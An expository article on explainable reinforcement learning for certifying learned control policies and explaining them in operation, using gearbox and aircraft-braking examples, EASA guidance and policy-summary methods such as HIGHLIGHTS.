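# Explaining Learned Agents to Domain Experts: Certification Before Deployment and Use in Operation

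## Learned policies, the people who inspect them and the two moments of explanation

A learned agent is a computer program that acts by a rule, called its policy, that was produced by training rather than written by a person. Engineers have built such agents to cool data centres, recommend videos, move robots and change the gears of a car. Where a mistake could injure someone or ruin equipment, somebody has to decide before deployment whether to let the policy act. Certification is the formal version of that decision, a finding, based on evidence, that a system may serve a stated purpose under stated conditions. Domain experts, such as pilots, control engineers or doctors, may inspect the policy and advise on it. Once the agent is running, other people face a smaller and more urgent decision about whether to go along with what it is doing. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning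 develop explanations for both situations. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from this field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

### A gearbox controller, part by part

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) used it to train a controller that determines when an automatic transmission changes gear. The controller is small enough to describe completely.

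Every half second the agent receives three numbers: the speed of the car, the speed of the engine and the position of the accelerator pedal. Together these make up the state. The agent responds with an action, here the gear to engage. A simulated car then drives on for half a second, while a simulated driver works the pedals to follow a prescribed speed curve, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that rates the result:

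reward = −α × |prescribed speed − actual speed| − fuel burned

Both terms are penalties, so the best possible reward is zero. The weight α determines how heavily the reward penalizes straying from the speed curve relative to using fuel; the team used values between 0.1 and 1. The policy assigns a gear to every state, written π(s) = a. Some policies instead assign a probability to each action. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

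A gear that saves fuel now may be the wrong one when the car has to accelerate a moment later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent corrects this estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

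Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the Q-value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and η sets the size of the correction. In an invented example, the estimate for sixth gear is −40, the half second in sixth gear brings a reward of −1.6, the best Q-value in the new state is −38, and γ is 0.9. These give a new value of −1.6 − 34.2 = −35.8, which is better than the agent had estimated. With η at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to −39.58. After enough such corrections, the agent can simply take the action with the highest Q-value. The network in a more recent gear-shifting system, from *Reinforcement Learning with Distributed MPC for Fuel-Efficient Platoon Control* (2026), computes a Q-value for each of the commands shift down, hold and shift up.

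Laflamme and colleagues first tried to store the Q-values in a table. They abandoned it because each entry had to settle separately, someone first had to divide the speeds and pedal positions into intervals by hand, and a table holds no learned values for situations that training never reached. They then used a neural network, trained with a method that adjusts the policy directly. The network passes the three inputs through layers of weighted sums, and nearly every weight affects nearly every decision. No line in it covers light acceleration at 60 km/h. An engineer can query the network for the gear it selects in any one state, and with three inputs can check nearly all of them. The team queried 100 values of each input, a million states in total. With ten inputs, the same grid would have 10²⁰ points.

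The car industry has mostly avoided the problem. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, makes no provision for machine learning, and control engineers still use look-up tables that they can check entry by entry. So Laflamme and colleagues translated one of their policies into a table of 30 entries. In one entry, which applies above roughly 40 km/h with the pedal at most half down, the table selects eighth gear until the engine passes 3,667 revolutions per minute, and then fifth. Shifting down at speed in this way contradicts a driver's experience, so an engineer who reads the table can spot the entry and change it. However, the original network had stayed in eighth gear at the corresponding moment of the test drive, so the error was in the translation, not in the policy.

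### Why a good average score does not settle certification

One could judge the policy by its results instead of reading it. On the American test cycle used for training, the network behind that table reached 46.5 miles per gallon, against 38.8 for the standard controller. The test rules allow ten speed faults, which occur when the car leaves the permitted band around the speed curve for more than a second. Both controllers had eight, so the learned policy is clearly better by these measures.

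But different behaviour can earn the same score. With α at 0.5, a gear that leaves the car 2 km/h off the curve and burns 0.6 units of fuel earns −1.6, and so does a gear that leaves it 1 km/h off and burns 1.1 units. Laflamme and colleagues trained many policies that earned similar rewards, but each balanced fuel and speed differently.

Averages also hide where a policy fails. Suppose one controller scores 80 on each of ten routes, and another scores 88 on nine of them and 8 on the tenth. Both average 80, but nobody would certify the second for the tenth route. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a factory, where an algorithm has to work on every robot. They recommend reporting each component of the reward separately, counting violations of each safety constraint, and looking at the worst part of the distribution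 as well as its mean. On the worst tenth of routes, the first hypothetical controller scores 80 and the second scores 8.

These repairs are sensible, but they only cover what somebody thought to measure. The gearbox reward included nothing about comfort or mechanical wear, and the learned policies changed gear much more often than the standard controller. Splitting the reward into fuel and speed parts would not have exposed that. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the owners of a system often have no clear picture of what they want until an agent has improved one quantity at the expense of another, and they may take safety constraints so much for granted that nobody writes them down. The best reason to involve domain experts is that they know these unwritten requirements.

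A score also depends on the test conditions. When Laflamme and colleagues ran their policies on other standard driving cycles without further training, the policies performed worst on the two with the most high-speed driving, which least resembled the training cycle. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to include a purer case in a benchmark, a cooling controller with no bugs in its code that is trained in summer weather and deployed in winter.

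Even policies that behave identically in a task may behave differently when conditions change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes several policies that were trained to imitate the same expert and verified to behave identically in the task, although their networks differed internally. Combinations of these policies could outperform the individual members when conditions shifted, which would be unlikely if the members all still acted alike. An approval therefore has to specify the range of conditions it covers, called the operational design domain, because evidence from inside that range provides little information about behaviour outside it.

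### Who has to decide what

The developer decides whether to change the reward, the training conditions, the network or the code. An explanation helps if it leads to the cause of a fault. The developer can also be an AI. Rachum and colleagues propose giving the debugging work in their benchmark to an AI coding agent, partly because such agents increasingly do work that engineers used to do.

The domain expert judges whether the behaviour makes sense in the field and when it stops making sense. The expert advises but usually signs nothing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes domain experts as people who know their subject deeply but know little or nothing about machine learning, and whose typical question is whether the model is good. It recommends simple material for them, such as accuracy scores or charts of the most important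 inputs. That seems not enough for certification, because the expert needs to see behaviour. An accuracy score is another average, and a transmission engineer cannot tell from it that the gearbox shifts too often.

An expert's surprise is also limited evidence that an agent has made a mistake. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 research seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues recall move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which was first considered a mistake and later the brilliant move that led to victory. An expert who sees a strange action should therefore ask what the agent gains by it, because sometimes the agent has found something the expert did not know.

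The certifying authority decides whether the system may operate, for what purpose and within what limits. It wants documents because it must be able to defend that decision later. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors require formality, which can conflict with the simplicity end users look for. The end user, who works with the agent or acts on its advice, decides whether to rely on it at a given moment. The accident investigator decides what caused a failure and what has to change before the agent, or others with the same policy, may continue operating.

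The transparency standard IEEE P7001, as summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), gives a somewhat different list: end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. It has no separate group for developers or domain experts. The standard covers people who are owed an explanation of a finished system, whereas an inspection before certification depends heavily on people who can still get the system changed.

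### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as why the policy has just selected fifth gear. A global explanation describes how the policy behaves across many states, for instance that it stays in high gears at moderate speeds and shifts down when the driver presses the pedal. Saulières places a third target between the two, a particular sequence of actions. The seminar report by Baier and colleagues separates the number of states an explanation covers from the length of time it covers, which the words "local" and "global" conflate. For example, an explanation of one overtaking manoeuvre covers many seconds of a single drive, while a rule about braking on ice may concern a single instant in each of thousands of drives.

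A set of local explanations does not necessarily explain the policy as a whole. A common type of local explanation ranks the inputs that most influenced an action, and might show that pedal position mattered most for a downshift. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), point out that such a ranking does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. A reviewer could read a hundred rankings, find each one plausible, and still not know whether the policy uses extra fuel now to save more later.

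### Design time and run time

Design time is the period before deployment, when people can still change, restrict or refuse the policy. Run time is the period in which the deployed agent acts or advises. The two call for different explanations mainly because people face different decisions in each.

| | Design time | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this policy be allowed to act, and where? | Should I accept this action now? |
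| Who decides | Certifying authority, with developers and domain experts | End user |
| Object | The whole policy | One decision |
| Usual type of explanation | Global | Local |
| Time available | Hours or weeks | Seconds |
| Result | Approval, restriction, retraining or refusal | Reliance or override |

An explanation that works well for certification may be useless in operation, and the reverse is also true. A reviewer with two weeks can work through 30 table entries or several hours of recorded driving, and wants to because the last entry may be the dangerous one. A driver in traffic can't do this. A one-line reason for the present gear can help the driver, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from it about the other states. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make a related distinction between "debugging"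 an agent and "teaming" with it. They warn that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help an end user decide how far to trust the agent.

How much scrutiny happens at design time and how much in operation depends on the speed of the system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give a range from milliseconds, for a physical robot or a recommendation service, to minutes, for building controls. A building operator might well read a reason before accepting a new setting. The gearbox agent chooses twice a second, so a driver won't weigh each choice and can at most switch to manual. For agents that fast, nearly all the scrutiny has to happen at design time.

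The columns overlap. Engineers are often end users. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of deployed explanation tools in which the main users were machine-learning engineers debugging their models. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* reports, from interviews, that people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. Some methods also serve both moments. The 30-entry gear table is a global explanation for the engineer who reads all of it and a local one for the mechanic who looks up a single entry.

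Accident investigators fall between the two columns. They arrive after the event and, like end users, start with one decision or a short run of them, but they have weeks to work and may send the whole policy back for retraining. Gyevnar and Towers count accident investigation as debugging, together with the checks before release. Investigators also have a problem of their own, which is to separate the agent's decision from what happened in the world afterwards. If a car loses speed after a gear change, the policy may have chosen badly, or it may have chosen well given its information about the road, and the car then hit a patch of ice that no sensor reported.

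## What certifying authorities ask an explanation to show

Aviation has the most developed official scheme. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Level 1 systems help a person who decides and acts. Level 2 systems can choose and carry out actions themselves, while a person oversees and can override them at any time. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system arrived at its results, in enough detail and at the right moment.

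The agency then divides explainability by audience. "Development and post-ops" explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Operational explainability serves end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and has to suit the work they are doing. Investigators are grouped with engineers because both want to see the system's inner workings in detail. They look for causal links between inputs and outputs, the limits of the model, and conditions in which it performs poorly. End users mainly want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done.

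### From a list of people to a choice of method

Three numbered objectives put this into practice. As an invented example, suppose a learned policy controls the brakes of a taxiing aircraft. Its state is the aircraft's speed, the distance to the next stop line and the surface friction, and its action is a braking force between 0 and 100%. Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning to a later update, so the example shows how the objectives would apply, not how EASA has applied them.

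Under objective EXP-01, the applicant (the company seeking approval) lists everyone other than the end users who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life. For each, it records a role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including assumed training and skills. The list must include at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, but domain experts are not listed separately. A test pilot who reviews the braking policy before approval is not acting as an end user at that point, so the applicant would have to add the role. Recording the assumed expertise is useful because the pilot's favourable opinion is worth very little if the applicant assumes that the pilot can read a chart of input weights and the pilot can't.

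EXP-02 asks what each of these people needs from an explanation. EASA expects the answer to support at least three goals.

Certifying authorities ask, among other things, for an explanation to strengthen the link between input and output. In conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each line of code back to a requirement. They can't do that with the weights of a neural network, so an explanation has to supply some of the missing connection, for instance by showing that the policy starts braking earlier on a wet surface.

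Certifying authorities also ask for explanations that help detect residual bias, a systematic error that remains after training. For example, if the training simulator produced few icy mornings, the policy may brake too late on ice. The check covers the trained model, the inference model that runs on the aircraft's hardware, or both, since converting the trained model into the inference model can change its behaviour.

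The remaining goal, the absence of unintended behaviours, is much harder to reach. An expert can show that an unintended behaviour exists by finding one state in which the policy releases the brakes just before an occupied runway, but cannot show that there are none by watching a thousand good stops. Reviewers can rule them out for the gear table described earlier by reading all 30 entries, but they see only a sample of a network's behaviour. Explanations can contribute evidence towards this goal, but proof would require an exhaustive check or a mathematical bound.

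Under EXP-03, the applicant then chooses and documents its explanation methods at the item level, the output level, or both. An item is the software or hardware that contains the model. Item-level explanations are global, and output-level explanations are local. EASA intends item-level explanations mainly for people involved in development and investigation, and considers output-level explanations useful to everybody because they can be simpler. For examples of methods, EASA refers to a 2021 report it produced with the company Daedalean. The examples include pictures of the input that most strongly activates part of a network, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected an output.

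These examples come from networks that process images, and the agency calls them illustrative. For the braking policy, the equivalent of a saliency map would be an input ranking like those discussed earlier, so the applicant would also need methods that show how actions play out over time.

The three objectives also set no pass mark, either for fidelity or for the share of faults that reviewers should be able to find. The chosen methods must meet the needs the applicant has specified, but an applicant could claim this without testing whether an expert can use them to find a fault. EASA describes the area as one of current research and expects to add objectives as good practice emerges.

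The later objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-08, concern confidence estimates and the monitoring of inputs and outputs, which matter most in operation. EXP-09 requires the applicant to record what investigators will need. Recording must start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and on an aircraft the memory must survive a crash. Investigators must be able to reconstruct from the data the order of inputs and outputs and any breakdown in communication with the crew. For a learned policy, they could feed the recorded inputs to the same network, confirm that it again brakes too late, then lower the friction value and see whether it brakes sooner. They would need the exact version of the network that was on board.

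### Learning assurance before explanation

EASA treats explanation as impractical without prior learning assurance. Learning assurance is the planned work of showing, to a suitable level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. An explanation describes the policy in the states that somebody examined. If the braking force varied erratically from one metre to the next, an explanation of the policy at 40 metres from the line would not predict its behaviour at 41. With evidence of robustness, a reviewer can extend a finding to neighbouring states.

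"Impractical" seems too strong for finding faults, though, because a transmission engineer can see that a downshift at high speed is wrong without any prior assurance. Assurance also depends on explanation. EASA wants explanation methods to support learning assurance, and admits that the assurance process alone may leave a neural network too opaque. A reviewer can therefore reject a policy based on an explanation alone, but should not approve one on that basis.

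A good explanation is also not enough to get a learned model approved for the most dangerous functions. Aviation engineers give each item an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, with A the most demanding. At first, EASA will not accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, in aircraft items at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will start with level D. The agency's reason is that there are no accepted ways yet to demonstrate compliance at the highest levels.

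### What is law and what is still a proposal

None of these objectives is law, and EASA says that Issue 02 is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. EASA can still make a concept paper binding on a single applicant by writing its contents into the conditions for a particular project. In its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

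EASA is preparing general rules, and in November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's terms of reference, the rulemaking task behind the notice builds on Issue 02, whose objectives cover supervised learning and, in an initial form, unsupervised learning. Comments were due by 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. A second proposal is planned to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but it had not been published by 10 September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on that date that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on the first proposal.

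Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August. The draft would also add symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and Level 3 systems, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The agency's announcement does not specify what an applicant would have to show about a learned policy.

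*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds. The operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system was declared able to handle, serves as a substitute for traceability. An applicant who cannot trace a braking command to a written rule can at least show that the command arose in those conditions. This would give domain experts a large role, since a pilot who cannot interpret a neural network can still notice that the declared conditions leave out slush.

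The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under the sectoral laws in Annex I. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the binding EU law on aviation safety, and EASA (2026) presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aircraft makers can therefore expect to meet those requirements largely through aviation rules.

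### A proposal written for learned policies

In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) of Delft University of Technology go further than the agency's 2024 guidance and state what evidence an applicant should present for a learned policy. Their framework has no legal force, and they hope to develop it with regulators.

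They sort applications into four levels, by how critical the task is for safety and how much authority the policy has compared with the human user. The severity classes come from the safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization. An applicant unsure of the level should assume the stricter one, and the requirements accumulate, so a level B application also has to meet those for C and D. For a policy held in a neural network, the main ones are:

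| Level | Worst foreseeable result | Evidence about decisions | Evidence about actions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Reduced safety margin that a person can cover | Successful examples from expected operations | Actions in the most common states | Declaration that existing functions do not suffer |
| C | Less efficient operations, discomfort or a few injuries | Examples that fairly represent the operating range | The same, plus sequences of actions | Extensive robustness tests |
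| B | Potentially fatal injuries | Use only in tested combinations of state and action | The same, with no temporary "bad" states | New certification |
| A | Many deaths | Use only in tested combinations of state and action | The same, plus safeguards and contingency plans | New certification after any change |

A state-to-action mapping lists what the policy does in each state examined. For the taxiing aircraft, a reviewer would search it for forbidden actions, such as releasing the brakes close to an occupied runway. Engineers obtain a sequence by taking the action for one state, calculating the state that follows, looking up the action there and repeating the process. A sequence can show faults that a list of single states cannot, such as the aircraft stopping beyond the line because it began braking too late, even though every command was permissible.

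A temporary bad state is one that the policy enters to get a better result later. It might approach the aircraft ahead too closely in order to reach the gate sooner. Ribeiro and colleagues want applicants to declare such states and assess their risk, and they rule them out at levels B and A. They acknowledge that an agent barred from certain states explores less during training and may end up with a worse policy.

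The evidence about decisions depends on how the agent stores what it has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues consider tabular methods, such as the Q-value table the gearbox team tried first, fully explainable. At levels B and A, they require an analysis of every table entry. Approximate methods, including all that use neural networks, allow only partial explanation, by input rankings or by diagrams of how the action changes as the main inputs vary. This limit is the reason for the restriction to tested combinations.

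This comes close to equating "explainable" with "possible to list in full". A computer can check a table of a million entries, but no pilot will read it, and it gives the pilot little idea of why the policy brakes when it does. A short set of rules fitted to the policy would be readable but somewhat less faithful to it. The framework is also inconsistent, because its level B requirements for the training environment again include a full analysis of all states and actions, with no exception for neural networks. Read literally, they would bar every neural network from levels B and A.

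### Tested combinations in a continuous state space

Speed, distance and friction vary continuously, so the aircraft's state will almost never exactly match one that somebody tested. Taken literally, the restriction would therefore very rarely let the policy act.

Rounding the inputs makes it feasible to check every state in small cases. Suppose the braking policy receives speeds up to 15 metres per second in steps of 0.1, distances up to 200 metres in steps of 0.1, and 70 values of friction. That gives 150 × 2,000 × 70 = 21 million states. At 10,000 queries a second, a computer can obtain the policy's action in every state in 35 minutes. Simulating a complete stop from each state would take longer but is still feasible. With ten inputs, the grid of 10²⁰ points described earlier would take more than 3,000 years even at a billion queries a second.

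A looser reading would count a state as tested if it lies close enough to one that was. This needs a guarantee that the policy does not change abruptly in between, which engineers can write as

|π(s′) − π(s)| ≤ L × d(s, s′)

where d is the distance between two states and L is the fastest rate at which the action can change. If L is 5 percentage points of braking force per metre, and the team tests every metre with speed and friction held fixed, no position is more than half a metre from a tested one. The braking force there differs from a tested value by at most 2.5 points.

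A gearbox policy chooses among separate gears, so it needs a different condition. If each Q-value changes at a rate of at most L, the preferred gear stays the same within distance d of a test point as long as its Q-value there exceeds the next highest by more than 2 × L × d. But the number of test points needed still multiplies with every added input, and for large networks the upper bounds on L that engineers can prove are often too high to be useful.

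Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a third reading in their hazard requirements for level A, which call for safeguards against states and actions outside the tested range. Checking each input separately against its range is not enough. If a team has tested fast taxiing on dry concrete and slow taxiing on ice, fast taxiing on ice is within the tested range for both speed and surface, although nobody has tested it. The monitoring EASA asks for in EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range, so it could catch this case if it checks the inputs jointly.

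A safeguard also needs a fallback that can take over from the policy. A taxiing aircraft can usually just stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a conventional controller that can recover from whatever situation the policy has left it in, and the handover must finish before recovery becomes impossible.

So the restriction can work for a policy with a few rounded inputs, or for one with a proven limit on abrupt changes and a safe fallback. For a policy with dozens of continuous inputs and neither safeguard, it amounts to a refusal. That may well be right at levels B and A, but it would exclude many of the tasks engineers use neural networks for.

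### When the policy changes

Retraining can change any weight in a network, and Ribeiro and colleagues regard the result as a new model. An expert's findings therefore apply only to the version the expert inspected. If a pilot finds that the policy brakes too late on ice and the developer retrains it with more icy conditions, the retraining may also change the braking on dry concrete that the pilot had already accepted.

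At level B, the framework allows an applicant who extends the training to new situations to have only the extension certified, after demonstrating that the existing behaviour has not changed. For the small braking policy, the developer could run the old and new networks on all 21 million states and show the pilot only those where the commands differ. With ten inputs, the comparison would again cover only a sample, so the demonstration would be weaker. At level A, every repair requires a complete certification, which might tempt an operator to leave a known minor fault unrepaired.

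Ribeiro and colleagues report no trial of the framework, so it is unknown whether reviewers who follow it would catch dangerous policies. They say their next step is to apply it to systems in the final stage of development.

### Where an explanation fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the braking policy, the main claim might be that the aircraft stops before the line in all approved taxiing conditions. Three narrower claims support it, and each needs its own evidence: the simulator resembles real taxiways, the policy brakes in time in the tested states, and a safeguard takes over in other states.

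An explanation can support a narrow claim, for example that the policy responds correctly to friction. Test results alone may mislead. If the simulated aircraft always taxied slowly on slippery surfaces, the policy could pass every test by responding to speed and ignoring friction. A diagram of braking force against friction, with speed and distance held constant, would show that the braking force did not change with friction.

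In 2022 Yan Jia, John McDermid, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues worked through a safety argument for a machine-learning system that advises doctors on taking patients off mechanical ventilation. They concluded that explanation methods can contribute useful evidence to a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

An assurance case can also have explainability as its main claim. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, from the British research programme Project Bluebird, does this for an agent trained to manage aircraft in a simulation of London's airspace. Proving such a claim would not mean the agent is safe, since a clear explanation may show exactly how it is dangerous.

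An applicant who uses an explanation as evidence has to show that it matches the policy, and that the reviewers would have noticed a fault if there had been one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one policy in five has a serious fault, that reviewers find half of these faults, and that they never raise a false alarm. Of 100 policies, 20 are faulty, and 10 of those pass the review along with the 80 sound ones. A policy that passes therefore has a 10 in 90 chance of a serious fault, or about 11%. If reviewers found nine faults in ten, the chance would be 2 in 82, or about 2.4%.

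## Choosing which behaviour the expert sees

The most direct way to inspect a learned policy is to watch it work. A simulator can produce a thousand taxiing runs overnight, but a pilot who gives each run three minutes needs 50 hours to watch them all. Researchers therefore build policy summaries, which are small selections of states and actions meant to represent the whole policy, usually shown as short video clips. A pilot can't notice a fault that the summary leaves out, so it matters how the program chooses what to include.

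### HIGHLIGHTS, step by step

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, start from the idea that a state is important if the choice of action there makes a large difference. A driver who misses a motorway exit faces a long detour, while taking one city street instead of the next may cost nothing. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, measures the difference as the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values:

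I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and scores the importance of every state the agent reaches. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, so the viewer sees what led to the decision and what followed. After picking a state, the algorithm skips the next 50 to keep clips from overlapping. In the experiments, it ran 50 games and kept five clips.

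High-scoring states are often alike, and an expert learns little more from five clips of the same near miss than from one. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces it only if the new state scores higher. Less important situations can then stay in the summary if they differ from the others.

As an invented example, suppose the taxiing policy from the previous section chooses among three commands, and the summary has room for two clips.

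| Situation | Q, no braking | Q, gentle braking | Q, hard braking | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear taxiway | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Occupied runway ahead | −50 | 9 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| Ice before the stop line | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | No |

On the ice, the aircraft will slide past the line unless it brakes hard at once. With accurate Q-values of, say, −50, −40 and 5, the state would have scored 55 and its clip would have replaced the one of the clear taxiway. But the agent met too little ice in training to learn that the commands lead to different results. This error makes the policy dangerous on ice and also keeps the clip out of the summary. A selector that relies on the agent's own estimates can show hazards the agent has learned about but may miss those it hasn't. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states people consider important, and they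 suggest combining the scores of several agents.

The formula is also sensitive to the worst action, so if one command is absurd in every state, every state looks important. A later version, which *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) used as a baseline, subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. That would reduce the occupied runway's score from 60 to 1, because both braking commands are safe there. The ice would score 0.

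A hazard also has to occur in a run before any formula can score it. If ice appears in one run in 1,000, then 50 runs have about a 5% chance of including it, and 2,000 runs have about an 86% chance. Simulated runs take few resources, so developers should do many more than 50 and start some in icy conditions.

### Picking the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the scores hidden and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

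In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Someone who chose correctly half the time with random clips would therefore do so about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips misled people, probably because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made the odds about four times as high as the basic algorithm did when people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. It made no significant difference for the other pairs.

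These are good results for a five-clip summary, but picking the better of two policies is easier than a certification review, since the better one may still be dangerous. Participants were also poor judges of how much they had learned. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers thought a short summary was sufficient because they didn't know what it had left out. A reviewer's feeling of having seen enough is therefore weak evidence that they have.

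### Where two policies disagree

One way around an agent's blind spots is to compare it with another agent. Amitai and Amir run one policy in the simulator and check, at every step, which action a second policy would have taken. When the actions differ, the program runs the second policy for a few steps, records where it ends up, and returns to the point of disagreement, where the first policy resumes. They then repeat the process with the roles swapped, because the acting policy determines which states come up.

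Many disagreements hardly matter, such as overtaking on the left or on the right. The program ranks them by how far apart the two branches end:

importance = |V(end of first branch) − V(end of second branch)|

V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the taxiing policy brakes gently on ice, and a second policy, trained on more ice, brakes hard. Under the first policy, the aircraft ends up beyond the line. The first policy gives this outcome a value of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Under the second policy, the aircraft stops in time, and the values are 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 1.7. The importance is the difference between the totals, 0.8, which is high enough to be included in the summary even though the first policy gives both outcomes the same value.

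A disagreement summary works only if the second policy has learned something the first has not. Two policies trained in the same simulator, with too little ice, may well choose the same wrong command. The method seems best suited to retraining. If the old and new versions have too many inputs to compare state by state, the summary would pick out the most consequential differences among the states they reach.

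Amitai and Amir showed 74 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs. The three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. In all three pairs, participants who saw disagreement summaries identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The HIGHLIGHTS group had trouble recognising the best agent, apparently because it looked indecisive in one clip, hopping between logs.

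The advantage was smaller when 45 workers judged which agent in a pair gave higher priority to, for example, speed or distance from other cars when driving on a motorway. Disagreement summaries did significantly better for one of the two pairs, mainly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane. They did worse on one question about the other pair, though that difference could be due to chance. Their clips showed one agent driving fast along an empty lane, which made it look as if keeping its distance was a low priority. When a summary has only five clips, people's conclusions can depend on which ones happen to be selected.

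### Rare, uncertain and difficult states

A selector can also use information other than the gap between Q-values. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) proposes several criteria calculated from a record of the agent's training and test runs.

| Element | How the program finds it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent states | Counts the visits to each state | Routine behaviour, or gaps in experience |
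| Certain and uncertain states | Measures how evenly the agent spread its choices over the actions | Settled habits, or unsettled decisions |
| Minima and maxima | Compares a state's value with those of the states that can follow | Difficult or favourable situations |
| Sequences | Finds a likely path from a minimum to a maximum | How the agent gets out of difficulty |

The measure of evenness is −Σ p ln p / ln N, where p is the share of visits on which the agent took each action and N is the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it took every action equally often.

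Visit counts don't depend on the agent's Q-values. An icy stop line that appeared in two runs out of 2,000 would rank among the rarest states however wrongly the agent valued it. But most rare states are harmless, so the few shown to the expert might not include the icy stop line.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the criteria on three Frogger agents, two of which they had deliberately impaired. The "high-vision" agent noticed cars from more than twice the usual distance and became so cautious that it mostly lost lives by running out of moves. The "fear-water" agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200. Reaching a lilypad on the far side earned only 5,000. The agent never reached one in 2,000 test games. It crossed the road and then stayed out of the water until a car hit it or its moves ran out.

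The researchers recruited 82 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the answers of 77. Each worker saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with the three agents shown side by side, and believed the agents were human players. The workers then marked the regions of the game where each player spent its time and where it needed practice, and rated its overall ability.

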